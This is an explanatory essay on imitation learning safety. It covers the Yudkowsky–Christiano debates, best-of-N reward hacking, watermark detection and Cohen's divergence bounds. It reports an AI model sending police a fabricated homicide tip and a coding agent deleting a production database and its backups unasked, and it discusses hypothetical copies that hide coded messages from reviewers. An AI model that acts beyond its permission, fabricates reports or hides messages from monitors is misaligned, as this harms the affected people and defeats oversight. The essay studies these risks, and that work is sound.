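In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's assignment was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but no rule stopped the model from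 submitting a form. The model came to a page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer.

The website's records had the tip marked as spam, and nobody at the police department received it, so it did not mislead an investigation. Anthropic told the police about it in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and said it was changing its training.

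A real witness might have written the same tip. But there was no witness, so the tip was false, and it mattered because the form was real. An observer who judged only whether the text looked human would have found little wrong with it.

A more damaging case involved a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses rely on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, reproduces the command, a request to delete one storage volume.

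Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's later explanation that it was trying to fix a credential mismatch and had "guessed instead of verifying". A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. It is clearer why the damage was so extensive. Railway allowed destructive actions through its programming interface without confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both.

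The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, and after the incident it extended that delay to deletions made through its API.

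Neither agent is a pure imitator. Both are built on models that were trained further after learning to predict text, and neither was copying a particular person whose choices could be used to identify deviations. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an imitator would make such an error, but they do show how much a single action can do when a system has access to a live form or a production database. Both errors look more like random slips than timed deviations, since one happened on a randomly selected page and the other when the agent ran into an obstacle.

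### Guards, consistent demonstrators and limited harm

One objection is that institutions already guard their irreversible actions. If a second person has to sign each payment and catches 95% of the misdirected ones, the imitator's chance of misdirecting at least one large payment in a year falls from 64% to about 5%. Railway's 48-hour delay is a similar safeguard, and would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to undo.

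But people have to know where dangerous actions are possible. Railway had a delay on its dashboard but none on the interface that programs use. In another case, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

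A guard's average performance is also misleading when deviations are timed. Suppose the second signer misses 5% of false payments because she does not check anything that arrives on the last afternoon before a holiday. That rate holds for slips made at random times, but an imitator that has learned her habits can get past her every time by waiting for that afternoon.

Another reply is that demonstrators are most consistent where the stakes are highest. The bookkeeper files taxi receipts under either heading, but she never sends a large payment to an unknown account. Consistent behaviour is easier to learn than random choices, so an imitator should be most accurate on high-stakes steps. This is plausible for actions that come up often in the records, but many irreversible actions are rare.

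The bookkeeper makes only twenty large payments a year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from few cases, gives an outcome that has not occurred in twenty trials a probability of 1 in 22, or about 5%. A real imitator would do better if it could apply what it had learned from other payments and from written procedures, but its training would do little to make it do so. A 5% error rate on all twenty payments adds about one nat to the year's total log loss, about as much as the 55/45 habit adds over two hundred taxi receipts. A developer looking only at the average loss over ten thousand steps would hardly notice the difference.

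The reply that best fits the documented cases is that a wrong step without follow-up usually does limited harm. The police never acted on the tip, and PocketOS got its data back. People notice damage and repair it, and an imitator that behaves well afterwards does not stop them. But recovery is not certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a deletion that reportedly erased months of work and left a finished season unable to air.

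Even that loss is far from the outcomes that concern Cohen and Hutter. Total control over humanity would take a long series of actions against people who resist, so one payment or deletion is not enough. The exception is a step that starts another system with its own goals, or gives such a system new access. The imitator could then go back to copying the bookkeeper perfectly while the other system carried out the remaining actions.

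## The case that imperfect copies become dangerous when combined

An owner who likes one imitator of the bookkeeper can run a thousand and have them divide up the work, check one another or compete to write the best version of a document. Eliezer Yudkowsky would trust an exact copy of a good person as much as the original, but he doubts that anyone can safely build a very capable system out of many inexact copies.

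### A system built from many imitated people

In 2018, Yudkowsky criticised Paul Christiano's proposal for capability amplification. In this method, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into parts and gives them to several copies of an agent that imitates people. Engineers then train a new agent to imitate the whole team, give the person copies of it, and repeat the process. OpenAI tried the method on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, where a system can join short paths into longer ones. These tasks test whether the method builds ability, but they involve no human values, so they can't test whether it would lose them.

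In the version Yudkowsky had in mind, each simulated person works for one day, passes messages to others and never sees the whole task. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written rules. Yudkowsky argued that just as the room can give good answers without the man understanding them, it can do harm even if he is kind. Good people who operate the parts of a computer by hand can't steer a program they don't understand, even if they are free to change an occasional symbol.

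The same thing could happen with copies of the bookkeeper. One copy lists the suppliers who rarely complain, another works out what the company saves by paying each invoice late, and a third combines these into a payment schedule. Each copy has done an ordinary task, but the schedule cheats the suppliers who rarely complain.

Christiano agrees that a group of well-behaved agents may still behave badly. In *universality and security amplification*, he calls an agent "corrigible" if it is honest, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct mistakes, and he describes two ways a group of such agents might not be corrigible. The group might set up a harmful search by accident, for example by asking one copy what the user wants and another which behaviour best satisfies that description. Or it might favour certain patterns of behaviour as messages pass through it, until the surviving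 patterns pursue their own goals.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can behave worse together than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, they scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points lower with refusals excluded. Managers split the work into subtasks, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into a subtask tended to disappear. When some agents raised concerns by email, others ignored the concerns and left them out of later messages, which is a small example of a group favouring one pattern of behaviour over another.

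With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost vanished in the consultancy tasks and a sepsis treatment task, but stayed as large as before in a news recommendation task. The researchers found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT models. Since the teams and the single agents used the same model, the experiment isolates the effect of combining agents. It supports Yudkowsky's point about parts and wholes, but it does not measure how much worse things get when the parts are inexact copies.

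### Three ways for a copy to be inexact

Yudkowsky valued exact imitation because it avoids what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. Engineers can test whether a program does X, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test whether it does only X and doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem because its output has only the properties that the person's output would have. Yudkowsky said it was not obvious to him how fast this protection weakens as the imitation gets worse, and that the answer depends on what "close to the original" means.

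"Imperfect copy" could mean one whose outputs are numerically close to the person's. In that case, Yudkowsky expected the protection to disappear very quickly if something clever chose the differences. Changing two digits of the account number on a payment order leaves the order almost identical but sends the money to someone else.

Alternatively, the copy might behave exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thought that if people knew for certain this was the only difference, they would have a pretty good guarantee. A slightly less intelligent Christiano would still not hide a transmitter in a Rubik's Cube program.

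Finally, the copy might only pass a Turing test, meaning that people cannot tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thought this gives no protection against any harmful property that people cannot detect. For example, a copy could appear to file taxi receipts under "travel" or "entertainment" as randomly as the bookkeeper does, while using the two headings as the ones and zeros of a code. With forty receipts, it could pass an eight-letter password to anyone who sees the ledger, and a reviewer would notice nothing odd about any one of them.

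The kind of inexactness therefore matters more than the amount. A slower bookkeeper might get hundreds of entries wrong in a year, and a reviewer could find and correct each one. The password takes only forty entries, all of them acceptable. But in both of Yudkowsky's dangerous cases, something has to choose the differences. Copying errors that nothing has chosen are much less likely to form a message or redirect a payment to a particular person.

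Yudkowsky also gave a numerical example of how a large system could multiply a tiny deviation. He imagined a system that sends a quadrillion messages, including a billion that could each corrupt the result if replaced with a false version. If a treacherous predictor gave each false version a probability of only one in a million, about a thousand would get through, although the predictor would be almost as accurate as an honest one. Yudkowsky estimated that it would take seven million comparisons with real people to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against such a predictor, and 14 million if there were many bad predictors and some could get lucky. Christiano's best guess was that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor.

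Yudkowsky thought better copying might not come in time to help, because it is harder to copy someone exactly than to build something that outperforms them. For example, he thought it would be easier to build a program that could beat the Go master Shusaku than one that could imitate him well enough to fool a scholar. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible.

### Random copying errors in the 2021 thread

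The argument resumed three years later, in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Edouard Harris illustrated the idea there with a hypothetical man named Bob, who was trustworthy and clever. If engineers could train a model to act like Bob and run it a million times faster than a person, it could spend a million years' worth of thinking in one year on how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Harris at first thought Yudkowsky was objecting that nobody could find a person they trusted enough.

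Yudkowsky replied that the problem was the copying. "The imitated Bobs are imperfect", he wrote, and they would kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Harris then restated the objection, saying that the biggest risk is an inaccurate copy, even if the copying errors are random rather than adversarial. On this view, anyone who could make those errors as small a risk as Bob's own character would already have built a human-level AI, and somebody else would have built one years earlier by an easier route. Yudkowsky answered, "Closer, yeah." He added that extremely complicated arrangements would break even a faithful copy of Bob, but he expected such schemes to fail long before that point.

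This is the boldest form of the view, because it no longer needs a clever adversary to choose the errors, and it has the least support. "Closer" is not full agreement, and neither man explained how random errors would become lethal. A copy of Bob with random lapses might well spend its million years on a plan that doesn't work.

Hubinger agreed that plain imitation of Bob would be unsafe to scale up, but his concern was the model's objective. A model that behaves like Bob might be a mesa-optimiser, with an objective of its own that merely happened to produce Bob-like behaviour during training. He wanted a "myopic" agent, whose only objective is to make its next action match what a large team of Bobs would do. Such an agent might make mistakes, but he argued that it would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

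Richard Ngo, another participant, asked why a model trained in this way would not simply acquire the long-term goals of the people it imitated. Hubinger accepted that training on imitation alone would probably produce a model with the wrong aim, and said that other steps of his plan were meant to prevent this. His answer does not cover systems in which something selects among the copies' outputs. Such a system can develop a harmful tendency even if none of its copies has a harmful aim.

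### How selection gives random errors a direction

Suppose the company's owner has the imitator write 1,000 drafts of the monthly payment plan, and a program picks the draft that leaves the most cash in the bank. By accident, one draft omits the payroll tax and another pays it twice. The rest pay it once and leave about the same amount of cash. If the owner picked a draft at random, the company would be equally likely to underpay and to overpay, and both would be rare. But the program picks the draft that omits the tax, because that draft leaves the most cash and the program does not check whether the tax is paid.

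If each draft omits the tax with probability ε, and the program compares N drafts, the probability that the winner omits it is

P = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 63%, so the company would miss the tax payment in seven or eight months a year on average. It would almost never pay twice, because a draft with a double payment can be chosen only if every draft contains one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence between drafts chosen as the best of N and ordinary drafts as ln N − (N − 1)/N. Here that figure is an upper limit, because many drafts have the same score.

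| Drafts compared | Chance that the winner omits the tax | KL divergence from a single draft, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 nats |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 nats |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 7.5 nats |

The owner can get the same result as comparing a thousand drafts at once by comparing ten at a time over three rounds. Suppose the program picks the best of ten drafts, and engineers train a new imitator that copies the winners perfectly. The new imitator omits the tax 1% of the time. After a second round the figure is 9.5%, and after a third it is 63%. Christiano's procedure also trains each new agent on the work of a team of earlier agents, so the effects of any selection within the team could build up in the same way.

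Whether selection does harm depends on which errors the score rewards. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. Random noise in the score is also fairly harmless if it is normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues show that the highest-scoring output is then better than average, though not by as much as its score suggests. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.

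Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this disappointment to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Under their assumptions, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or keeps falling. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some scoring errors help when developers use the score for training.

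Gao and colleagues used one large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. As they selected answers more strongly by the smaller models' scores, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. They removed the answers that a safety filter rejected and picked the highest-scoring of the rest. With one scoring model, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one answer per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With another scoring model it fell to 6.8%, although the answers and the filter were the same. The effect was much smaller than in the payroll example, where the bad draft is selected every time. But Wachi and colleagues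 prove that if unsafe answers are sufficiently overrepresented among the very highest scores, the probability of selecting one approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even if the average errors of the filter and the scoring model are tiny.

Selection is therefore only a partial answer to the question that Harris and Yudkowsky left open. The score determines the direction, so a program that rewards cash in the bank produces missed tax payments. Only a different score would favour a long plan to gain power. A score based on profit over several years might come closer, because control over money and people helps with most business goals.

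### Christiano's replies

Christiano did not want his proposal to depend on perfect imitation. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", and he wanted to ensure that their mistakes did not include harmful optimisation, which he regards as the source of misalignment. A copy could then be much less clever than the original without becoming dangerous.

He hoped to achieve this with two tools. *Informed oversight* means that a smarter agent checks a weaker one and can see enough of its internal workings to recognise hidden side effects. *Reliability* means finding situations where an agent would behave badly, or understanding it well enough to know there are none. Christiano called both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed" if either proved impossible to solve.

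An overseer would help in the payroll example, but selection would favour whatever the overseer missed. If the overseer caught 99% of the drafts that omit the tax, the chance of a bad winner among 1,000 drafts would drop from 63% to 1%. With 100,000 drafts, the chance would be 63% again.

Combining copies also makes random lapses more likely to matter. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a process combines ten of its decisions and any failure ruins the result, the process fails 9.6% of the time. Christiano's remedy is to have three copies each propose an action and then vote. If their lapses are independent and the good copies recognise each other's proposals, it takes two bad copies to cause a failure, and the failure rate per decision drops from 1% to about 0.03%.

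The best evidence for this approach is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The paper used language models to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. It split the task into the smallest possible steps, took a vote on each one and flagged suspicious answers to reduce shared errors. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake, whereas a system that gets 1% of steps wrong should fail after about a hundred. Combining imperfect copies can therefore make a system far more reliable than its parts.

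But each step of that puzzle has a correct answer that the copies can agree on. Many decisions have no such answer, and Christiano acknowledges that voting then works less well. If 99 out of 100 answers are good, but the copies that give them cannot agree with one another, voting may never get the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also sway the vote.

Voting among copies does not protect against what Christiano calls an attack, a message that makes every copy misbehave in the same way. If a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will also persuade ten copies that are shown it. He proposed splitting each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He thought it fairly safe to assume that 100 million random questions would not include an attack, but quite unsafe to assume this of 10³⁰ questions. How often real copies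 fail together has to be determined by testing.

### What Yudkowsky asserts and what he demonstrates

Yudkowsky's case is strongest where a single counterexample is enough. His example of good people operating a computer by hand shows that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. His point about the Turing test follows from the test's definition, since a test based on what people notice cannot rule out anything they miss. Christiano accepts both points.

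Yudkowsky gave no argument for his expectation about how fast safety is lost when outputs are numerically close to a person's. His calculation about a quadrillion messages assumes a treacherous predictor, so it does not support the claim about random errors that he partly endorsed in 2021. He came closest to describing a mechanism in 2018, when he suggested that a large group of copies might run something like a genetic algorithm, which keeps whatever wins the approval of the people inside it. He expected such a process to learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one", but thought that people could avoid it by dividing up the work in the right way.

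Christiano had not shown his side to be right either, because he did not yet have the oversight and reliability tools that were supposed to make imperfect copies safe. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break difficult thinking into simple parts, and he wanted to settle it by running experiments on small tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

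## How small deviations add up, and what the proved bounds cover

How quickly an imitator's errors accumulate depends mostly on whether they tend to go in the same direction. If an imitator gets every ledger entry wrong by one dollar, and each error is as likely to be too high as too low, most of the errors cancel out. If the errors are also independent, their variances add, so the sum of T one-dollar errors has a standard deviation of √T dollars. After 10,000 entries, the ledger is typically off by about $100.

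Now suppose that 50.5% of the errors are too high and 49.5% are too low. The errors then lean upwards by an average of one cent (0.01) per step. This lean does not cancel, so over T steps it adds 0.01 × T to the total.

| Steps | Typical total from random errors | Total from a lean of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

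The accumulated lean equals the typical net random error after 1/lean² steps, which here is 10,000. An auditor who looks at the first hundred entries will almost certainly miss the lean, but after a million entries it accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy.

Errors that share a cause can have the same effect even if they don't lean either way on average. If every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of the total after T steps is T + T(T − 1)c. With c = 0.0001, the typical total after a million steps is about 10,000, as large as the total the lean produces. The only difference is that nobody can predict whether the ledger will come out too high or too low.

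### Measuring a lean in watermarked text

Some developers put a small lean into AI-generated text on purpose, as a statistical watermark. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to pick out a "green list" of favoured tokens at each step, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key then counts how many green tokens a text contains. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give the detection score as the excess count divided by its standard deviation in unmarked text:

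z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a watermark's green list holds half the vocabulary, and 55% of a text's m tokens come from it. The text then has 0.05m more green tokens than expected by chance. The standard deviation is 0.5√m, so the score, which is the excess divided by the standard deviation, is 0.1√m. It reaches 2 after 400 tokens and 4 after 1,600. Unmarked text scores above 2 about once in 44 texts, and above 4 about once in 32,000.

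*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) turns this around and calculates the length needed for a given score:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ),

where ε is the relative excess, 0.1 in this example. Because ε is squared, a lean half as strong takes four times as many tokens to detect. The paper therefore expects paraphrasing to delay detection, since a weakened watermark still shows up in a long enough text.

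Real watermarks usually have a stronger bias than 55%. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested several methods on a small language model, with each detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Detection improved with length for every method, and most caught nearly all marked texts longer than 100 tokens. Two methods needed only 20 tokens to do this, while another caught about half at that length. In those two methods, the key fully determines each token, so each token provides more evidence than it would if the method only favoured a list of tokens.

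The detector's key identifies which tokens to count, but an auditor of an imitator may have no equivalent. Without the key, each word looks like a normal choice. An auditor who suspects that the bookkeeper's imitator favours some supplier, but doesn't know which, has to test them all. With a thousand suppliers and a threshold of 2, about 23 would look suspicious by chance. A threshold of 4 would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but detecting a bias of the same strength would then take four times as many entries.

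### Divergence as a budget

KL divergence measures a small, steady bias and a single drastic deviation on the same scale. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use it to limit a system's total deviation over its whole run, with the imitator's distribution as the first argument. If the demonstrator would cause an event with probability p, an imitator that makes the event certain must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the demonstrator. When p is 2 in a billion, that minimum is about 20 nats.

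An imitator can use the 20 nats at a single step, which would be a timed deviation. For example, it might always approve a certain large payment that the bookkeeper would approve with a probability of 2 in a billion. The imitator can also spread the 20 nats over a thousand steps. Suppose the bookkeeper approves 98% of routine invoices and questions the other 2%, while the imitator approves every one. Each approval adds only 0.02 nats and is what she would probably have done, but she would approve a thousand invoices in a row only about twice in a billion attempts.

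A smaller budget can still make the event much more likely. If the imitator raises its probability from p to q, the budget K has to cover at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For an event with p equal to 2 in a billion, this gives the following limits.

| Total budget | Highest probability the imitator can give the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 6% |
| 5 nats | 28% |
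| 10 nats | 53% |
| 20 nats | almost 100% |

The 55/45 habit spreads one nat of divergence over two hundred taxi receipts. If the imitator instead concentrated that whole nat on one catastrophic event, it could raise the event's probability from 2 in a billion to 6%.

A fixed limit on total divergence also limits how far a consistent lean in one direction can add up. When each error is one unit up or down, a small lean adds about half its square to the divergence at each step, so a lean of 0.01 adds about 0.00005 nats. That is half a nat over 10,000 steps and 50 nats over a million. If the divergence is limited to K nats over T steps, the lean can add up to at most about √(2KT), which is √(2K) times the typical random total. For a limit of 20 nats, this ratio is about 6.3, however long the imitator runs. The lean's total can't grow in proportion to T, because the imitator has to lean less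 at each step of a longer run to stay within the limit.

The watermark fits the same formula. A 55/45 lean adds about 0.005 nats per token, so K is 2 nats after 400 tokens and 8 after 1,600, and √(2K) gives the detection scores of 2 and 4. The budget therefore also measures how easily someone could tell the imitator from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues likewise interpret it as the evidence an observer could expect to gain about which of the two was acting.

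A per-step limit on divergence gives no such protection. At 0.02 nats per step, an imitator accumulates 20 nats every thousand steps, enough to make the 2-in-a-billion event almost certain. A safety guarantee for a long run therefore needs a limit on total divergence that grows more slowly than the number of steps.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues prove such a limit in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for the imitator that Cohen and Christiano debated in 2021. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as when a driving system gets a new car after every crash. The paper's setting has no restarts, and the imitator starts without knowing which candidate model describes its demonstrator.

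The imitator ranks its candidate models by weight, which reflects how well each has predicted so far. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α includes more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the models disagree, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

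Suppose two models remain for the taxi receipts. The true one gives "travel" and "entertainment" 50% each, and the rival gives them 55% and 45%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each label, 50% and 45%, and asks the bookkeeper about the remaining 5% of receipts. Her answers split evenly, so the totals are 52.5% for "travel" and 47.5% for "entertainment", which is half the rival's deviation from the true model.

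The example also shows the source of the safety guarantee. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never picks an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking can add only her own probabilities, multiplied by the chance of asking. If that chance is θ, then

imitator's probability ≤ (1 + θ) × demonstrator's probability

for every action at that step. Since θ is at most 1, no single step can make an action more than twice as likely. The imitator can't approve a payment with certainty if the bookkeeper would approve it twice in a billion times, however well the moment suits a treacherous model.

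But the small lean lasts a long time. Each answer from the bookkeeper provides about 0.005 nats of evidence against the rival, so it takes about 920 answers to cut the rival's weight to a hundredth of the true model's. If the imitator asks about 5% of the time, that takes about 18,000 receipts. By then, about 460 extra receipts will have gone under "travel", compared with a typical random imbalance of 68. If the rival's lean were half as large, the imitator would need four times as many answers and would ask half as often, so it would take about 147,000 receipts to discard the rival, with 1,800 misplaced in the meantime. The smaller lean does more total damage because it lasts eight times as long.

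Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator on the travel agency example, in which clients leave if their restaurant recommendations clearly don't match their wishes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the demonstrator, each assigning a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each of three clients' four preferences. At one point, the plausible models' probabilities for one combination of features for the second client ranged from 11% to 44%. The best-supported model gave 22%, but the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations.

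### How much the theorems guarantee

The paper's whole safety argument depends on the true model staying plausible. Theorem 2 guarantees this for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. In the travel agency example, α was 10⁻¹⁴. If the models started with equal weights, the chance that the true one would ever stop being plausible was at most about 5 in a billion.

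Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite run is at most

s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of available actions. The cube matches the arithmetic of the taxi receipts: telling two models apart takes a number of answers that grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, and those answers arrive only as often as the imitator asks. The theorem lets the imitator go on asking forever, but ever more rarely. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, while the number of questions would still reach about 2,000 after a million steps.

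The bound on total divergence follows from this. At each step the divergence is at most ln(1 + θ), which is no more than θ. If the cubes of t numbers add up to at most s, the numbers themselves add up to at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), which happens when they are all equal. With a correction for the chance that the true model drops out, Theorem 4 is

KL over t steps ≤ s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

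When a run becomes a thousand times longer, the permitted total divergence grows by a factor of 100, so the average per step falls to a tenth. The largest total lean within that limit can grow by a factor of about 316, compared with 1,000 for an unrestricted lean and 32 for random errors. The total divergence need not fall to zero. When Christiano asked how much training data would bring it down to a chosen small value, Cohen answered in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that no amount of data would bring his bound to zero.

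The constants are enormous. In a very easy case with two actions, two equally weighted candidate models and α set to 0.01, s is 120 million and the bound for 10,000 steps is about 240,000 nats, or 24 nats per step. The bound's average per step would fall to the 0.005 nats of the taxi habit only after about 10¹⁵ steps. In the taxi example, which has the same number of actions and models, the imitator accumulates about 23 nats in total before it discards the rival.

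Theorem 5 concerns the events that matter most for safety. For any event within the first t steps that the demonstrator would cause with probability p, the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays plausible is at most

t²s / [ ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/27p)^(1/3)) ]³.

The event can be any set of histories, such as a single transfer to a false account, a five-step fraud, or a year of slightly generous readings of one supplier's invoices. A bound on the total divergence applies however that divergence is spread across the steps. It doesn't require anyone to identify the dangerous steps beforehand or to assume that the errors are independent.

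This generality makes the bound very weak. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ln(1/p) to be larger than roughly s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), the budget in nats from Theorem 4. In the two-model example with 10,000 steps, the event must have a probability below about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. For an event with a probability of 2 in a billion, ln(1/p) is about 20 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover it even at the first step, where the requirement is about 490.

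The bound also tightens very slowly as events become rarer. Its denominator contains the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability, so dividing the bound by 1,000 takes an event whose negative log probability, in nats, is ten times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this improvement polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows only as a power of a logarithm. Longer runs also require rarer events, and a run 1,000 times as long needs an event whose negative log probability is 100 times as large.

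The guarantee is strongest for events the demonstrator would never cause. If p is zero, the imitator's probability is also zero while the true model stays plausible. The full bound must also include the chance that the true model drops out, which could be up to 2% in the two-model example. A smaller α reduces that chance but weakens the other bounds. Cutting α to a tenth multiplies s by a thousand, which raises the required cost of an event tenfold.

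Some of this weakness may come from the proof. In the travel agency example, the theoretical limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked fewer than 500 questions on average. In the 2021 debate, Cohen was 75% confident that his bound's dependence on the true model's starting weight is a weakness of the proof technique, not of the algorithm. The paper also suggests that having the demonstrator make every choice at first would often raise that weight considerably, unless the rival models behave almost exactly like her during that period.

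Improving the proof would not remove its assumptions. The true demonstrator has to be one of the candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would also keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it. Somebody also has to set α well below the starting weight of a model that nobody can identify, and the paper gives no general method for this. The demonstrator must remain available to answer questions indefinitely. Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the setting is fair, and this assumption fails if suppliers send more false invoices once they learn that a machine handles the accounts.

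### Two objections from the 2021 debate

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who took part in the debate, sketched a simpler rule for counting the questions. It assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same circumstances and chooses between two actions. It also assumes that malign models together start with a weight of at most ε, and that the true model starts with at least δ. The imitator acts if all surviving models agree, or if the models favouring one action outweigh the rest by more than ε. Otherwise it asks.

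At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, so this phase takes about log(1/ε) questions. Later, each question eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more from a total close to ε, so this phase takes about ε/δ more questions. Christiano agreed that this argument was enough for such a predictable demonstrator.

Real people are less predictable, so a treacherous model can shift probabilities slightly without making a clearly false prediction. Christiano expected the number of questions in this case to grow as ε²/δ², the square of the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's. If malign models had a thousand times the weight of the true one, the imitator would need on the order of a million questions instead of a thousand. With the 100-bit gap he considered possible, it would need about 10⁶⁰.

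Christiano expected the squared formula to hold but gave no proof. It is believable because the watermark and the taxi receipts both need four times as many observations when the shift is half as large. Cohen was also wary of assuming that results for predictable demonstrators carry over. He pointed out that probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. An imitator whose deviations fade over time could therefore still accumulate unlimited error.

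In the same debate, Kosoy also objected to judging safety one action at a time. She noted that an imitator's actions can do harm together even if each one follows a harmless hypothesis about the demonstrator, when the hypothesis changes from one action to another.

Suppose one hypothesis describes a bookkeeper who registers new suppliers without checking them but examines every invoice closely. Another describes a bookkeeper who pays invoices without reading them but investigates every supplier before registering it. Either bookkeeper would stop a false supplier from being paid. An imitator that follows the first hypothesis when registering suppliers and the second when paying them would pay the false supplier, even though each of its actions would be normal for one of the two bookkeepers.

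Theorem 5 avoids this problem because it compares whole histories and the rule limits each action to what the true model allows. The problem returns if the true model is missing from the candidates. Kosoy's sketch assumes that any predictor built only from harmless hypotheses is safe, which she said she would like to justify formally. She suggested assuming instead that every dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that even a program with a description of the demonstrator would need a lot of extra code to produce the strategy. The 2025 paper by Cohen and three colleagues gives a reason to doubt this assumption.

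### Training a reward-seeker to stay close to an imitator

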